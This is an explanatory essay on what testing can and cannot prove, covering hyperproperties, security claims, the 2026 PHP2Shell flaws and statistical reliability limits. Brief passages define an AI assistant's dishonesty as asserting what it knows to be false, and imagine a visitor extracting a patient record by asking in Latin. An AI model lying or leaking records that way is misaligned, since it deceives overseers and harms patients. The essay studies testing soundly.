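"The assistant eventually answers every request" is a liveness property. No finite run can refute it, because however long a tester waits, the answer could still arrive later. In practice the tester gives up at some point and reports a failure, but this tests a deadline rather than the original claim. "The assistant answers every request within two minutes" is a trace safety property, and a run refutes it if two minutes pass without an answer. A requirement that will be tested should therefore include a time limit.

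Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a trace safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement that a program finish with the right result combines a trace safety property, that it never finishes with a wrong result, and a liveness property, that it eventually finishes. Both parts matter because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, an idle system violates no trace safety property but never does anything useful.

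Safety in this sense has little to do with harm. Lamport says he "stole those terms from Petri nets", diagrams for modelling processes, where they have yet another meaning. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a trace safety property is serving requests in the order they arrive. Breaking that rule in a queue for prescription renewals might only annoy people, but an assistant that never answers a patient with chest pain violates a liveness property, and the patient could die. A proof that the assistant satisfies a trace safety property shows that it is safe only if the property covers the relevant hazards and doing nothing is harmless.

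### Requirements that compare runs

A visitor asks the hospital's assistant to pass a message to a neighbour. If the neighbour is a patient there, the assistant replies that it cannot discuss patients. If not, it replies that it knows nobody by that name. Neither reply contains anything confidential, and a checker that reads one conversation at a time would approve both. But because the replies differ, the visitor can tell from either one whether the neighbour is in hospital.

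Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a system's whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, and each of those sets represents a permitted system. A system with trace set T satisfies the hyperproperty **H** if T ∈ **H**. Hyperproperties can express every trace property, as well as many requirements that trace properties cannot.

Noninterference, a confidentiality policy formulated by Goguen and Meseguer, is the standard example. It requires that commands from high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users observe. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, for every trace of the system there must be another trace with no high-clearance inputs in which low-clearance users see exactly the same events. If the assistant is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outcome, a tester can reveal a violation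 with two runs. The tester sends the same messages as a visitor in both runs, but a doctor admits the neighbour beforehand in only one. If the replies differ, the assistant violates the policy.

Random behaviour complicates the comparison because two replies may differ by chance. Generalised noninterference allows for this by requiring, for any two runs, a third that combines the high-clearance inputs of the first with everything low-clearance users see in the second. A third run that the tester has not seen may still turn up later, so no finite collection of runs can refute the requirement. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that a monitor watching from outside can neither confirm nor refute many requirements of the form "for every run there is another that matches it". The paper's remedy is to give the monitor some information about which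 runs the system can produce.

Another option is a stricter policy that tests can refute. Observational determinism requires that any two runs that look alike to a low-clearance user at the start continue to look alike. A pair of runs can refute this, but the policy also forbids harmless randomness. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) note in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* that a password checker needs an exception because it has to reveal whether a guess is right. They also describe a program that counts down from a secret number to zero. It satisfies observational determinism, yet anyone who can time it learns roughly how large the number is. The policy covers only what the analyst includes in the traces, and these traces omit timing.

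Some violations take more than two runs to expose. Suppose a system splits a secret key into five shares, all needed to rebuild it, and is required never to release all five. If it releases a different share in each of five runs, it violates the requirement, but no four of those runs are enough to show this. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k*-safe if at most *k* runs are enough to expose any violation, so this requirement is 5-safe.

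Mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, and no finite number of tests can refute it. Suppose the target is a mean of two seconds and 1,000 test replies take 10 seconds each. The assistant could still meet the target, because it is logically possible that 9,000 further replies would take one second each and bring the mean down to 1.9 seconds. The hospital can still test response time in a morning, because a sample of typical messages supports a conclusion about probability. A maximum of two seconds per reply would instead be a trace safety property.

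### A permitted change that opens a leak

Programmers often start with a specification that leaves some choices open and settle them later. If every run of the new version was already possible in the old one, the new version is a refinement. Refinement never breaks a trace property, because if every old run satisfied the property, every new run does too. But it can break a hyperproperty, as a small system from Clarkson and Schneider shows.

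A system holds a secret bit, 0 or 1. It outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, and the specification does not say how it chooses. Under the security policy, the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A programmer then implements the choice so that the system always outputs the secret bit.

| Secret bit | Possible outputs before the change | Possible outputs after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
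| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

Before the change, both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy. The programmer's change removes the runs in which the output differs from the secret, so anyone who sees the output now knows the secret. Every run of the new system was also a run of the old one, so a tester who compares individual runs with the old specification will find nothing wrong.

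The original system is not very secure either. If it picks each of its three options equally often, its output matches the secret two-thirds of the time. The policy restricts which outputs are possible but not how often each occurs. Clarkson and colleagues add that an attacker who can influence the choice could exploit such a program.

A vendor could make this kind of change without noticing. Suppose an assistant picks at random from several acceptable replies, and an update makes it always give the one it ranks highest. All its replies are still acceptable, but the ranking may depend on a record the visitor must not see.

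### How many runs it takes

The table below assumes that the tester observes the system only from outside and cannot know whether they have seen every possible run.

| Type of requirement | Example | Runs that can refute it | Can a finite set confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace safety property | The assistant never opens a record without permission | One | No |
| Liveness property | The assistant eventually answers every request | No finite number | No |
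| Observational determinism | Runs that look alike to a visitor at the start stay alike | Two | No |
| *k*-safe hyperproperty | The system never releases all *k* shares of a key | At most *k* | No |
| Generalised noninterference | Any secret input is compatible with anything a visitor may see | No finite number | No |
| Mean over all runs | Replies take less than two seconds on average | No finite number | No |
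| Possibility | The assistant can book a slot | No finite number | Yes, one run is enough |

### When tests do confirm a claim

The "no" entries in the last column assume that the tester doesn't know whether any runs remain. A tester who knows that none remain can confirm a claim about every run. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, makes this point about functions with finitely many inputs.

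A function of one 32-bit number has 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible inputs. A computer running a million tests a second can try them all in 72 minutes. A function of two such numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the same computer would need about 585,000 years. A thousand computers, each running a billion tests a second, could do it in seven months. They could test every input to Dijkstra's multiplier in five hours, so exhaustive testing is now feasible for his example. His argument still holds for larger inputs, because a function of three 32-bit numbers would take the same thousand computers 2.5 billion years.

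Testing every input is enough only if the function is deterministic and has no memory. A function with a hidden counter could pass all four billion tests and fail on the next call. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, therefore limits exhaustive testing from outside to memoryless functions with finitely many inputs, such as simple circuits. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) raises the issue of determinism for AI agents that write software. If such an agent may act differently when given the same task again, one successful run is weak evidence about later ones. Exhaustive testing also needs an oracle that can judge every case, and it inherits any mistake in the specification.

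Narrowing a claim can make it possible to test exhaustively. The essay on Dijkstra's remark suggests claiming only that a function works for dates within 10,000 years of today. That covers about 7.3 million dates, which a computer can check in seconds. But dates outside the range may still matter for security. If one of them makes the program overwrite its own memory, an attacker can enter that date even though no ordinary user ever would.

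### Looking inside

Dijkstra concluded that engineers should stop treating mechanisms as black boxes. In *On the reliability of programs*, he estimated that testing the multiplier exhaustively would take 30,000 years. He explained that an engineer who studies a mechanism's internal structure can argue that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well".

Suppose a program sends patients under 16 to the children's clinic and everyone else to the adult clinic. For a tester who sees only the program's results, correct results for ages 15 and 16 don't rule out that it sends 43-year-olds to the wrong clinic. But a programmer who reads the code and finds a single comparison with 16, and nothing else that depends on age, can conclude that the two tests cover every age. The comparison divides ages into two classes, and one test per class is enough because the program treats all ages in a class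 the same way.

Knowing how a program is designed can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. A sorting network is a program that sorts by making a fixed series of comparisons, swapping two items whenever they are in the wrong order. Mathematicians have proved that if such a network correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones of a given length, it correctly sorts every list of that length. For ten items, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests are therefore enough to cover all 2³²⁰ lists of ten 32-bit numbers. The theorem doesn't apply to a sorting program of unknown design.

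A program's structure can also make a liveness property refutable. If a deterministic program receives no further input and its entire memory returns to an earlier state while a request is waiting, it will repeat the same steps forever. The tester can then report that the request will never be answered.

Perlis was therefore right that a few well-chosen cases can sometimes be enough. But someone has to show that they are the right cases by reasoning about the program's design, because tests can't show this. Dijkstra hoped that such reasoning could eventually reduce the number of tests to zero.

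### What tests can show about AI systems

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatic verification, argues that AI systems offer little of the structure that this reasoning needs. His 2023 paper divides requirements into safety, security and performance. Safety means that the system never reaches "bad states", which engineers define by explicit conditions on its variables. This is a trace safety property, so meeting it protects people only if the listed bad states include the real hazards. Tests can only falsify claims about safety or security, and failing to falsify them indicates only "a certain degree of validity".

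The same limit applies to ordinary software, but engineers can often supplement tests with a mathematical model of how the program works. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) sees no usable model of this kind for neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. He accepts that researchers have established some restricted properties, such as stability under small changes to an input, but says these are not the ones that matter for a whole system's trustworthiness.

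He then examines the shortcuts that testers use elsewhere:

- **One test per class.** This assumes that the system treats similar cases alike. But researchers can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference and the network classifies it wrongly. A correct answer on the first image is then no guarantee for the second.
- **Coverage.** Testers of ordinary software measure what share of the program's lines or branches their tests have exercised. They can do the same with the units of a neural network, but nobody knows how activity in those units relates to the situations that matter on the road.
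- **Testing the worst case.** A bridge that carries a heavy lorry will carry a light one. In simulations, driving systems that handled a difficult scenario sometimes failed an easier one with fewer vehicles around.

The failure of worst-case testing is perhaps the most troubling for anyone choosing tests, because the hospital cannot assume that an assistant that handles a complicated emergency will also handle a sprained ankle.

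Sifakis's 2023 paper also ranks six subjects by what tests can show about them. He says tests can give "conclusive evidence" for Newton's theory of the solar system and for the safety properties of a flight controller, because both have mathematical models. A vaccine trial gives statistical evidence. Tests of image classifiers and simulated self-driving systems might also give statistical evidence, if someone developed suitable sampling methods. He sees "no objective evidence" for ChatGPT's answers in natural language, because people have to judge them by subjective criteria.

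The ranking overstates the difference between its two ends. Newton's theory passed its tests for well over a century before astronomers found that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than the theory predicts, so the evidence was less conclusive than it looked. A flight controller that satisfies its model can still have the wrong requirements, as the Warsaw accident showed for braking logic. At the other end, some tests of language models are objective. Sifakis accepts in 2026 that an answer naming the capital of France can be checked against an outside source, and a program can detect a patient's record number in a reply to a stranger. Such tests can refute a claim about a language model as decisively as any test of a circuit. His objection is stronger for questions on which two competent judges may disagree, such as whether advice is appropriate or fair.

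The 2026 article adds a group of properties that tests of outward behaviour cannot even falsify. Sifakis calls them cognitive properties because they concern what a system knows and how it reaches decisions. Honesty is one example. In his notation, an agent *x* is dishonest about a statement *p* if says(*x*, *p*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬*p*), meaning that it asserts *p* while its stored knowledge represents *p* as false. If an assistant tells a patient that the earth is flat, the tester has found an error, but cannot call it a lie without finding out what the assistant had stored about the earth's shape. The hospital can avoid this difficulty where it only needs correct answers, because one wrong dose refutes the claim that the assistant always states the right dose, whatever the assistant had stored.

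## Why a vulnerability can be demonstrated and its absence cannot

Dijkstra's multiplier had too many possible inputs to test, but nobody was looking for one that would make it fail. Systems that need security have to withstand attackers who look for such inputs. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a security requirement. An exploit is an input, or a program that sends a series of inputs, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Someone who finds a working exploit can prove to anybody that the vulnerability exists. If people search and find nothing, it is much harder to say what they have learned.

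### What a working exploit proves

Two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, became public in October 2026, as Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell* (2026). Each could let a stranger run commands on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both. One, the memory-limit flaw, occurred when PHP abandoned a request that used too much memory and immediately began cleaning up after it. If PHP had been halfway through building a table of data, the clean-up code treated the unfinished table as complete, and an attacker could influence what it read there. The other, the stale-address flaw, let PHP keep the address of a piece of memory after the request that owned the memory had ended, and a later request could then fill that memory with an attacker's data.

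An exploit for either flaw is easy to judge. The attacker sends a request that makes the server run a command, for example one that prints the name of the account it is running under, and the server sends back the name. Anyone with the same software can try this on their own machine, without trusting the person who found the flaw or understanding why the exploit works. The requirement that no stranger can run commands on the server is a trace safety property, so one such run refutes it for that version in that setup.

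A report of an exploit is much weaker evidence than a demonstration. Screenshots of successful attacks circulated before the fixes came out, and the security researcher AndrewMohawk thought some of them looked like they came from an image generator (*Picking apart PHP2Shell*, 2026). The PHP security team judges a report only after a member has tried to reproduce it (Daubois, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026). Between the start of July and 21 October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

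An exploit may also fail on a server that has the flaw it targets. AndrewMohawk triggered both PHP flaws, but to run a command through either one, an attacker also needed memory addresses that depend on the particular PHP build, processor and server setup. A failed exploit therefore doesn't show that the server is secure, because the attacker may only have to adjust a few numbers.

### Why nobody can observe that a system is secure

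The Microsoft researcher Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from this asymmetry and draws a conclusion about security advice. The argument runs as follows:

1. To protect something is to avoid certain bad outcomes from now on, so a claim that a system is secure is about the future.
2. Without a time limit, no observation can refute a claim that an event will happen, because it may simply not have happened yet.
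3. People can therefore observe that a system is insecure, by seeing a bad outcome, but they can never observe that it is secure.
4. To refute the claim that some measure is necessary for security, someone would have to point to a secure system that lacks the measure.
5. Nobody can identify a system as secure by observation, so no observation can refute the claim.

Let Y be the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes and X the set of all systems that have the measure. "The measure is necessary" means Y ⊆ X, so a counterexample would be a system in Y but not in X. Observation cannot establish that a system is in Y, so it cannot establish a counterexample.

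The argument holds whatever counts as a bad outcome, but it assumes that people recognise one when it occurs. That assumption is optimistic, because some harms are hard to detect. For example, a thief who copies a patient's record leaves the original in place, so the hospital may never notice.

Herley's main example is passwords. A common rule requires at least eight characters, including capitals and special characters. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the rule, because however many more years pass without incident, its supporters can reply that somebody will guess the password eventually.

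Logic alone can't establish the rule either, because a deduction never yields more than its premises contain. To derive that a secure account needs a long password, someone has to assume, for instance, that attackers will try every short password. Under premise 2, no observation can refute that assumption.

### Enough is not the same as necessary

By contrast, a single counterexample can refute a claim that a measure is *sufficient*. For example, the claim that a random password of more than 40 characters is enough to prevent guessing is false if an attacker guesses one such password. Cryptographers make this kind of claim when they prove that a method of exchanging keys is secure under stated assumptions, without claiming that it is the only secure method.

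Evidence can disprove the claim that length is enough to make a password secure, but not the claim that length is necessary. Both claims can seem to follow from the same observations, such as long random passwords surviving while some short ones fall.

Herley shows how much this mistake can demand of users. Using a different password for each account is enough to stop a breach at one from opening the others. Someone with 100 accounts who treats this as necessary, and gives each a random 40-bit password, has to remember 4,000 bits of passwords and about 525 more to know which belongs to which account. That is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of π. Each measure is a reasonable way to stop one attack, but almost nobody can follow them all.

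### A checklist that grows

Evidence can therefore justify adding a measure to a security checklist, but it can't show that a measure is unnecessary. Suppose a visitor gets the hospital's assistant to reveal a record by asking for it in Latin, and the hospital adds a check for foreign languages. If no one tries the trick again over the next year, the hospital can't tell whether the check is useless or is deterring people.

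Herley found no evidence that following the usual advice to make passwords long and complex, never write them down and change them regularly leads to better outcomes. This doesn't make the advice worthless, but nobody was getting feedback on whether it worked. In a survey he cites, 231 security experts disagreed widely about which recommendations for ordinary users mattered most. In a 2017 interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, he says the profession took decades to discover that some of its password advice was wrong.

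It did eventually discover this, which shows that rules can sometimes be removed. A hospital can drop a rule because it wastes nurses' time, or because a redesign has removed whatever the rule protected. But the hospital can't point to an observation that proved the rule unnecessary, and the person who deletes the rule takes the blame if something goes wrong the following week. Unnecessary measures are most burdensome where people have to repeat them every day.

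### Versions of the claim that can be tested

Adding a time limit makes the claim testable. The claim that someone will guess a six-letter password within a year is false if the year ends and nobody has guessed it. But the hospital has to choose its password rule at the start of the year, before the result is known. By the end, it needs to know whether the password will survive the next year, against attackers who may have better tools. A time limit helps most when protection is needed only for that long, as with a door code for a three-day conference.

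Another way is to replace "secure" with a list of goals, such as encrypting all traffic and ending idle sessions after ten minutes. Designers often derive these goals from a threat model, which states what they assume attackers want, know and can do. An inspector can observe whether a system meets the goals, and can refute a claim that a particular measure is necessary to meet them. But an attacker may do something the goals don't cover, like the visitor who copies a password from the receptionist's monitor. Such a breach refutes the claim that the goals are sufficient for security, but no observation could refute the claim that they are necessary for it, so the original problem returns. If the hospital responds by adding a goal, it concedes that the list was only a stand-in for the security it wanted.

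Some authors instead call a system secure only if bad outcomes *cannot* happen. This definition is strong enough, because whatever cannot happen will not happen. However, nobody can observe that something is impossible, so someone has to prove it, and the proof needs assumptions about attackers. Herley points out that observation can expose some wrong assumptions but not others. If designers wrongly assume that attackers can't carry out some calculation, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. If they assume that attackers can obtain the file of scrambled passwords, and nobody ever could, no observation will correct them, and the hospital will keep paying for a defence it doesn't need.

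Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, write that nothing certain about the world can be learned from a mathematical model until someone checks how well it fits. A formula for falling bodies that assumes a vacuum works for a brick but not for a feather, and only measurement can establish that. Measurement is hard in security, so people are tempted to accept a model because its assumptions sound reasonable.

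Many practitioners would protest that they never meant "necessary". They only claim that changing passwords regularly makes accounts *more* secure. Herley treats this claim separately, because evidence can support it: if people who change their passwords suffer fewer break-ins, the measure seems to help. If they suffer more, it seems to do harm. The difficult case is when the two groups do equally well, because supporters of the measure then have three good replies:

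- It may be a second line of defence. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks.
- Attackers adapt. They may ignore one weakness for as long as another is cheaper to use.
- The attack may be rare. If it strikes one user in a million each year, a comparison of two groups of a million users might find one victim against none, which could easily be chance.

If no result would count against the measure, this claim is unfalsifiable too. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, lifeboats should save lives when ships sink, and regular password changes should reduce break-ins at hospitals from which thieves have stolen old passwords. If the changes make no difference there, the claim is false for those conditions. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated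 attacker" is too vague, because a supporter can always say that no attacker was motivated enough.

This remedy provides feedback but is less general, which seems a good tradeoff for whoever maintains the checklist. It helps less with a new system like the assistant, because there are no groups of hospitals to compare yet.

### Where guarantees about software break down

Herley's argument would apply to a locked drawer as well as to software. In *Guarantees in Security*, the computer scientist Böhme (2024) identifies nine obstacles particular to software, in three groups. Attackers have exploited most of these obstacles.

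| Group | Obstacle | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | Nobody knows every property the system needs | A cropping tool leaves the removed part of a picture in the file |
| Properties | A checkable rule captures only part of the property | A list of forbidden operations omits another route to the same harm |
| Reasoning systems | Assumptions may be false | Researchers found nine assumptions behind two designs with security proofs, and attacked the designs through each one |
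| Reasoning systems | The analysis leaves out lower levels of detail | A widely used implementation of a sound cryptographic method contained a memory error |
| Reasoning systems | Tests cover only some runs | Years of automated testing of a network monitor missed a division by zero that a person then found by hand |
| Reasoning systems | Logic itself has limits | No algorithm can recognise all malicious software |
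| Social and technical aspects | Every check relies on something unchecked | A doctored compiler, the tool that translates source code for the machine, can insert a weakness that the source doesn't show |
| Social and technical aspects | People want other things besides security | Vendors want early release, and users want speed |
| Social and technical aspects | Searching depends on incentives | A system that nobody bothers to attack may look secure |

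The cropping tool is Markup, which Google introduced with a new version of Android in 2018. In 2023 researchers discovered that its cropped files still contained the parts of the picture that users had cut away. Someone who cropped the number out of a photograph of a credit card and sent the result also sent the number. A tester who looked only at the picture on the screen would have seen nothing wrong. The requirement that cropping delete what it removes is obvious now, but people recognised it only after the tool had violated it for about five years. Similarly, the operating system core seL4 had a mathematical proof of confidentiality, but the Spectre attack extracted secrets from it through small differences in timing.

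Böhme concludes that people must assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system. By Herley's reasoning, no observation could refute this assumption, because nobody can show that a large system is free of flaws. Böhme's examples are all cases in which an attack or a search for flaws succeeded, so they make the assumption prudent but don't prove it.

He proposes learning as much as possible from each counterexample. Developers protect a system with some technique, and someone finds a vulnerability anyway. The developers then repair the system, work out why the technique missed the flaw, and change the technique so that it catches the most general version of that flaw. Then they invite the next attack. For a mathematically verified system, this can mean correcting an assumption or adding a missing property, and then redoing the proof.

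*The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026) describes a very similar procedure. After the October fixes, Bergmann wrote a rule that both PHP flaws had suggested: when PHP finishes a request, the data it keeps must not contain any address in the memory that the request used. He built one tool that makes PHP run out of memory at any chosen moment, and another that searches the surviving memory for addresses that break the rule. Two weeks later, a test run crashed in an unexpected place, and the second tool traced the crash to a new vulnerability in the code that handles time zones. PHP's developers rated it 9.2 out of 10 and fixed it on 19 November.

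The weak point of Böhme's procedure is that it stops when nobody can find another counterexample, which shows only that the search failed. The PHP developers were far from that point. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven critical problems in November, one of them an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

### How long PHP's flaws lasted

Cisco Talos' *Two critical RCEs in PHP core* (2026) says that the two October flaws affect every PHP version since 5.4, released in 2012. Daubois' *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026) traces the mechanism of the memory-limit flaw back to version 5.3, released in 2009. The mechanism is therefore at least 17 years old, but the usable vulnerability may be younger, because Daubois has not seen a working exploit for such old versions.

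A large part of the web ran on PHP during those years, but that use was a poor test of what happens when memory runs out at the wrong moment. Ordinary visitors seldom cause this, whereas an attacker can choose when it happens by sending a form with enough parts and headers. Billions of successful page views are therefore strong evidence that PHP serves pages, but almost no evidence that it withstands such a request.

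Signs of the flaw had also appeared earlier. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Calif, begins its history in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier vulnerability involving PHP's memory limit. He kept his exploit private, and two companies later built private exploits too. Public silence about a flaw is therefore weak evidence that nobody knows of it. In 2020 someone reported that certain long inputs exhausted memory and left temporary files behind, but the report led to little action.

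In 2024, PHP had its first external security audit in years. According to the PHP Foundation, a developer fixing one of the audit's findings noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw. The team suspected that an attacker could exploit it but found no concrete way to do so. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months because every option had drawbacks and, without a demonstrated exploit, the flaw had to compete for attention with problems whose impact was clearer. On 11 August 2026, Calif and OpenAI each reported that the flaw could be exploited or traced problems to the same root cause, and it became the Foundation's top priority. The eventual fix changed 390 files.

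### What a failed search is worth

In a penetration test, an organisation pays people to attack its own system. If the hospital's testers find nothing in two weeks, their report is worth something, and elementary probability gives an idea of how much. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the system has a certain kind of flaw, and *d* the probability that the search would find the flaw if it were there. After a failed search, the probability that the flaw exists is

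p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If *p* is 50% and the search would catch nine such flaws in ten, a clean result lowers the probability to about 9%. If it would catch only one in ten, the probability is still 47%. If the search could not have caught the flaw at all, the probability stays at 50%, however long the testers worked.

PHP's own tests were close to that last case. Bergmann counts more than 20,000 test files, along with a fuzzer, which is a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs. He gives four reasons why they missed the October flaws:

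- The fuzzer sent one request at a time, but a stale address does no harm until a second request arrives.
- The fuzzer rarely made memory run out at the particular step that mattered.
- Checks for memory errors ran on special builds of PHP that shut down differently from the ones on real servers.
- Those checks also left some memory in place that a real server would have released, so addresses pointing to it did not look stale.

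In each case the tested program behaved differently from the one in use, so running the same tests for another ten years would hardly have helped.

For the same reason, several clean reports are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that the searches differ. In an example where *p* is again 50%, each of four searches would catch the flaw half the time. If they succeed or fail independently, four clean results reduce the probability of a flaw to about 6%. If they share one blind spot, so that all four would find the flaw or all four would miss it, the probability is 33%, the same as after a single clean search.

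AI tools can share blind spots too. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it credits later reports from Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz with revealing the full danger. Calif did not expect to find anything critical, because "every lab" had already done extensive AI-assisted audits. Earlier that year, Calif had itself looked for remnants of a different family of PHP flaws and found nothing exploitable by default. Yet it found the memory-limit flaw within days of starting its new audit, by asking questions that Esser's old discovery suggested. The earlier searches were skilled and well equipped, but they evidently had a low *d* for this flaw.

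The hospital can estimate *d* by giving testers a system with known flaws. Bergmann ran his tools on two PHP versions that had the October vulnerabilities and on two that did not. He settled the tools' design beforehand and read the official repairs only afterwards, so he could not tune them to the answers. The tools distinguished the vulnerable versions from the repaired ones. Such a trial measures how well a search finds flaws like the known ones, but gives little evidence of how well it finds unfamiliar kinds. For example, no one would have planted Markup's flaw in a trial before realising it was a flaw.

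A clean report also loses value over time, even if the system stays the same. In 2024 PHP's developers could not find a way to exploit the memory-limit flaw, and in August 2026 two organisations reported its root cause on the same day. The hospital needs to know what next year's attackers will find, and they may have better tools than this year's testers had.

Böhme suggests treating a bug bounty, a standing reward for anyone who reports a vulnerability, as an "economic guarantee". If nobody claims the reward, finding a flaw presumably costs more than the reward pays. This works only if people know about the offer and can't sell the flaw for more elsewhere. Brokers have paid up to 3 million dollars for a complete attack on a phone, so a phone maker that offered 1,000 dollars and received no reports would have learned very little about its phone's security.

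## How low a failure rate testing can support

Ordinary patients, unlike attackers, don't look for inputs that make the assistant fail, so the hospital can treat tests of ordinary use as a sample of that use. If the assistant passes every test, the hospital still can't conclude that it never fails, but it can estimate an upper limit on how often it fails in ordinary use.

### Three divided by the number of tests

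Let *p* be the probability that the assistant fails on one randomly chosen query. If queries are independent, the probability of *n* queries without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one tester in 20 would see n demands without a failure. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the upper limit at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands therefore takes 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99% (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*).

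If the hospital runs 100,000 test conversations and none of them leaks a record, the upper limit on the leak rate is 3 per 100,000 conversations. At that limit, 1,000 real conversations a day would produce about 11 leaks a year.

A vendor with many customers has a harder task. Suppose it tests ten million queries without a failure. The true failure rate may be zero, but the vendor can't rule out a rate as high as 3 in ten million, which would mean 30 failures a day if the public sends 100 million queries a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the vendor needs 300 million clean queries, or three days of traffic. To lower it to one failure a year, it needs three years of traffic. In general, to claim at most one failure in a given period, the vendor would have to simulate three times that period's traffic before release.

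### A million years of testing

Some systems have to be much more reliable than this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers requirements typical of aircraft control, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. If testers run several copies at once, the average wait for a failure is divided by the number of copies.

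| Copies on test | Expected time until one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is also very weak evidence about the rate. A clean test at 95% confidence would take three times as long.

Butler and Finelli thought that projects could rarely afford more than ten copies, because each needed its own expensive hardware. Simulation is cheaper now, and a million simulated copies would accumulate 10¹⁰ hours in a little over a year. But the simulator would have to produce every dangerous situation about as often as real flights do, including situations that arise once in a billion hours, and nobody has enough flight records to check whether it does.

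Testers usually repair faults as they find them, so failures become rarer during testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement to predict the latest version's failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried one on a program whose failure probability was 98% per input after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair makes failures about four times rarer. A system that takes ten inputs a second needs a failure probability below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the ten-hour requirement, and the curve reaches that level after 23 repairs.

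But testers have to see the 23rd bug cause a failure before they can repair it. At the predicted rate, that takes about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model saves some time, but each remaining bug takes longer to appear than the one before. It also assumes that a trend observed over six repairs continues for another 17, down to failure rates hundreds of billions of times lower.

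### Systems that seldom have to act

A system that receives fewer inputs needs fewer tests. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the same ten-hour requirement needs about 32 years of testing for a system with one input an hour, 1.3 years for one input a day and 16 days for one input a month. They warn that systems with infrequent inputs often take longer to process each one, and that checking the answers also takes time. The exception therefore covers systems that seldom have to act and that testers can give inputs much faster than they would arrive in real use.

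Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. This requirement was modest because the plant had other defences, including a simpler shutdown system without software. The utility owned a simulator, and the parties agreed that it could produce representative emergencies and that they could judge every response correctly. Showing that the software met the requirement with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure, and the utility planned to run 5,000.

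If the software fails during such a test, the engineers have to repair it and test it again. Requiring another 4,603 clean demands gives the software no credit for its earlier successes, but it also ignores the earlier failure. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing one such test and a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100. Littlewood and Wright instead count every demand since testing began. With one failure, the total has to reach 6,635. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, it must then handle 5,635 more without error.

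The rule assumes that a repair doesn't introduce new faults. An AI vendor that retrains a model after each failed evaluation has much less reason to assume this, because retraining can change the model's answers to questions unrelated to the failure.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

An operator who will rely on a system next year needs to know how likely it is to run that year without failing. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reported in 1993 that after a system has run for *t* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another *t* hours without one is about one half.

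Suppose that the system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that the probability of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λt). Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, which states how plausible each rate seemed before the test. Here the prior treats all rates as equally plausible. After *t* clean hours, high rates have become less plausible, and the probability density of λ is t·e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving *s* more hours over this density gives

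∫₀^∞ e^(−λs) · t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s).

If *s* equals *t*, the formula gives a probability of one half that the system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. To be 99% sure of one more failure-free year, the operator must already have seen 99 of them. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, the formula requires about 10¹⁰ failure-free hours. Butler and Finelli reached the same figure by a different method.

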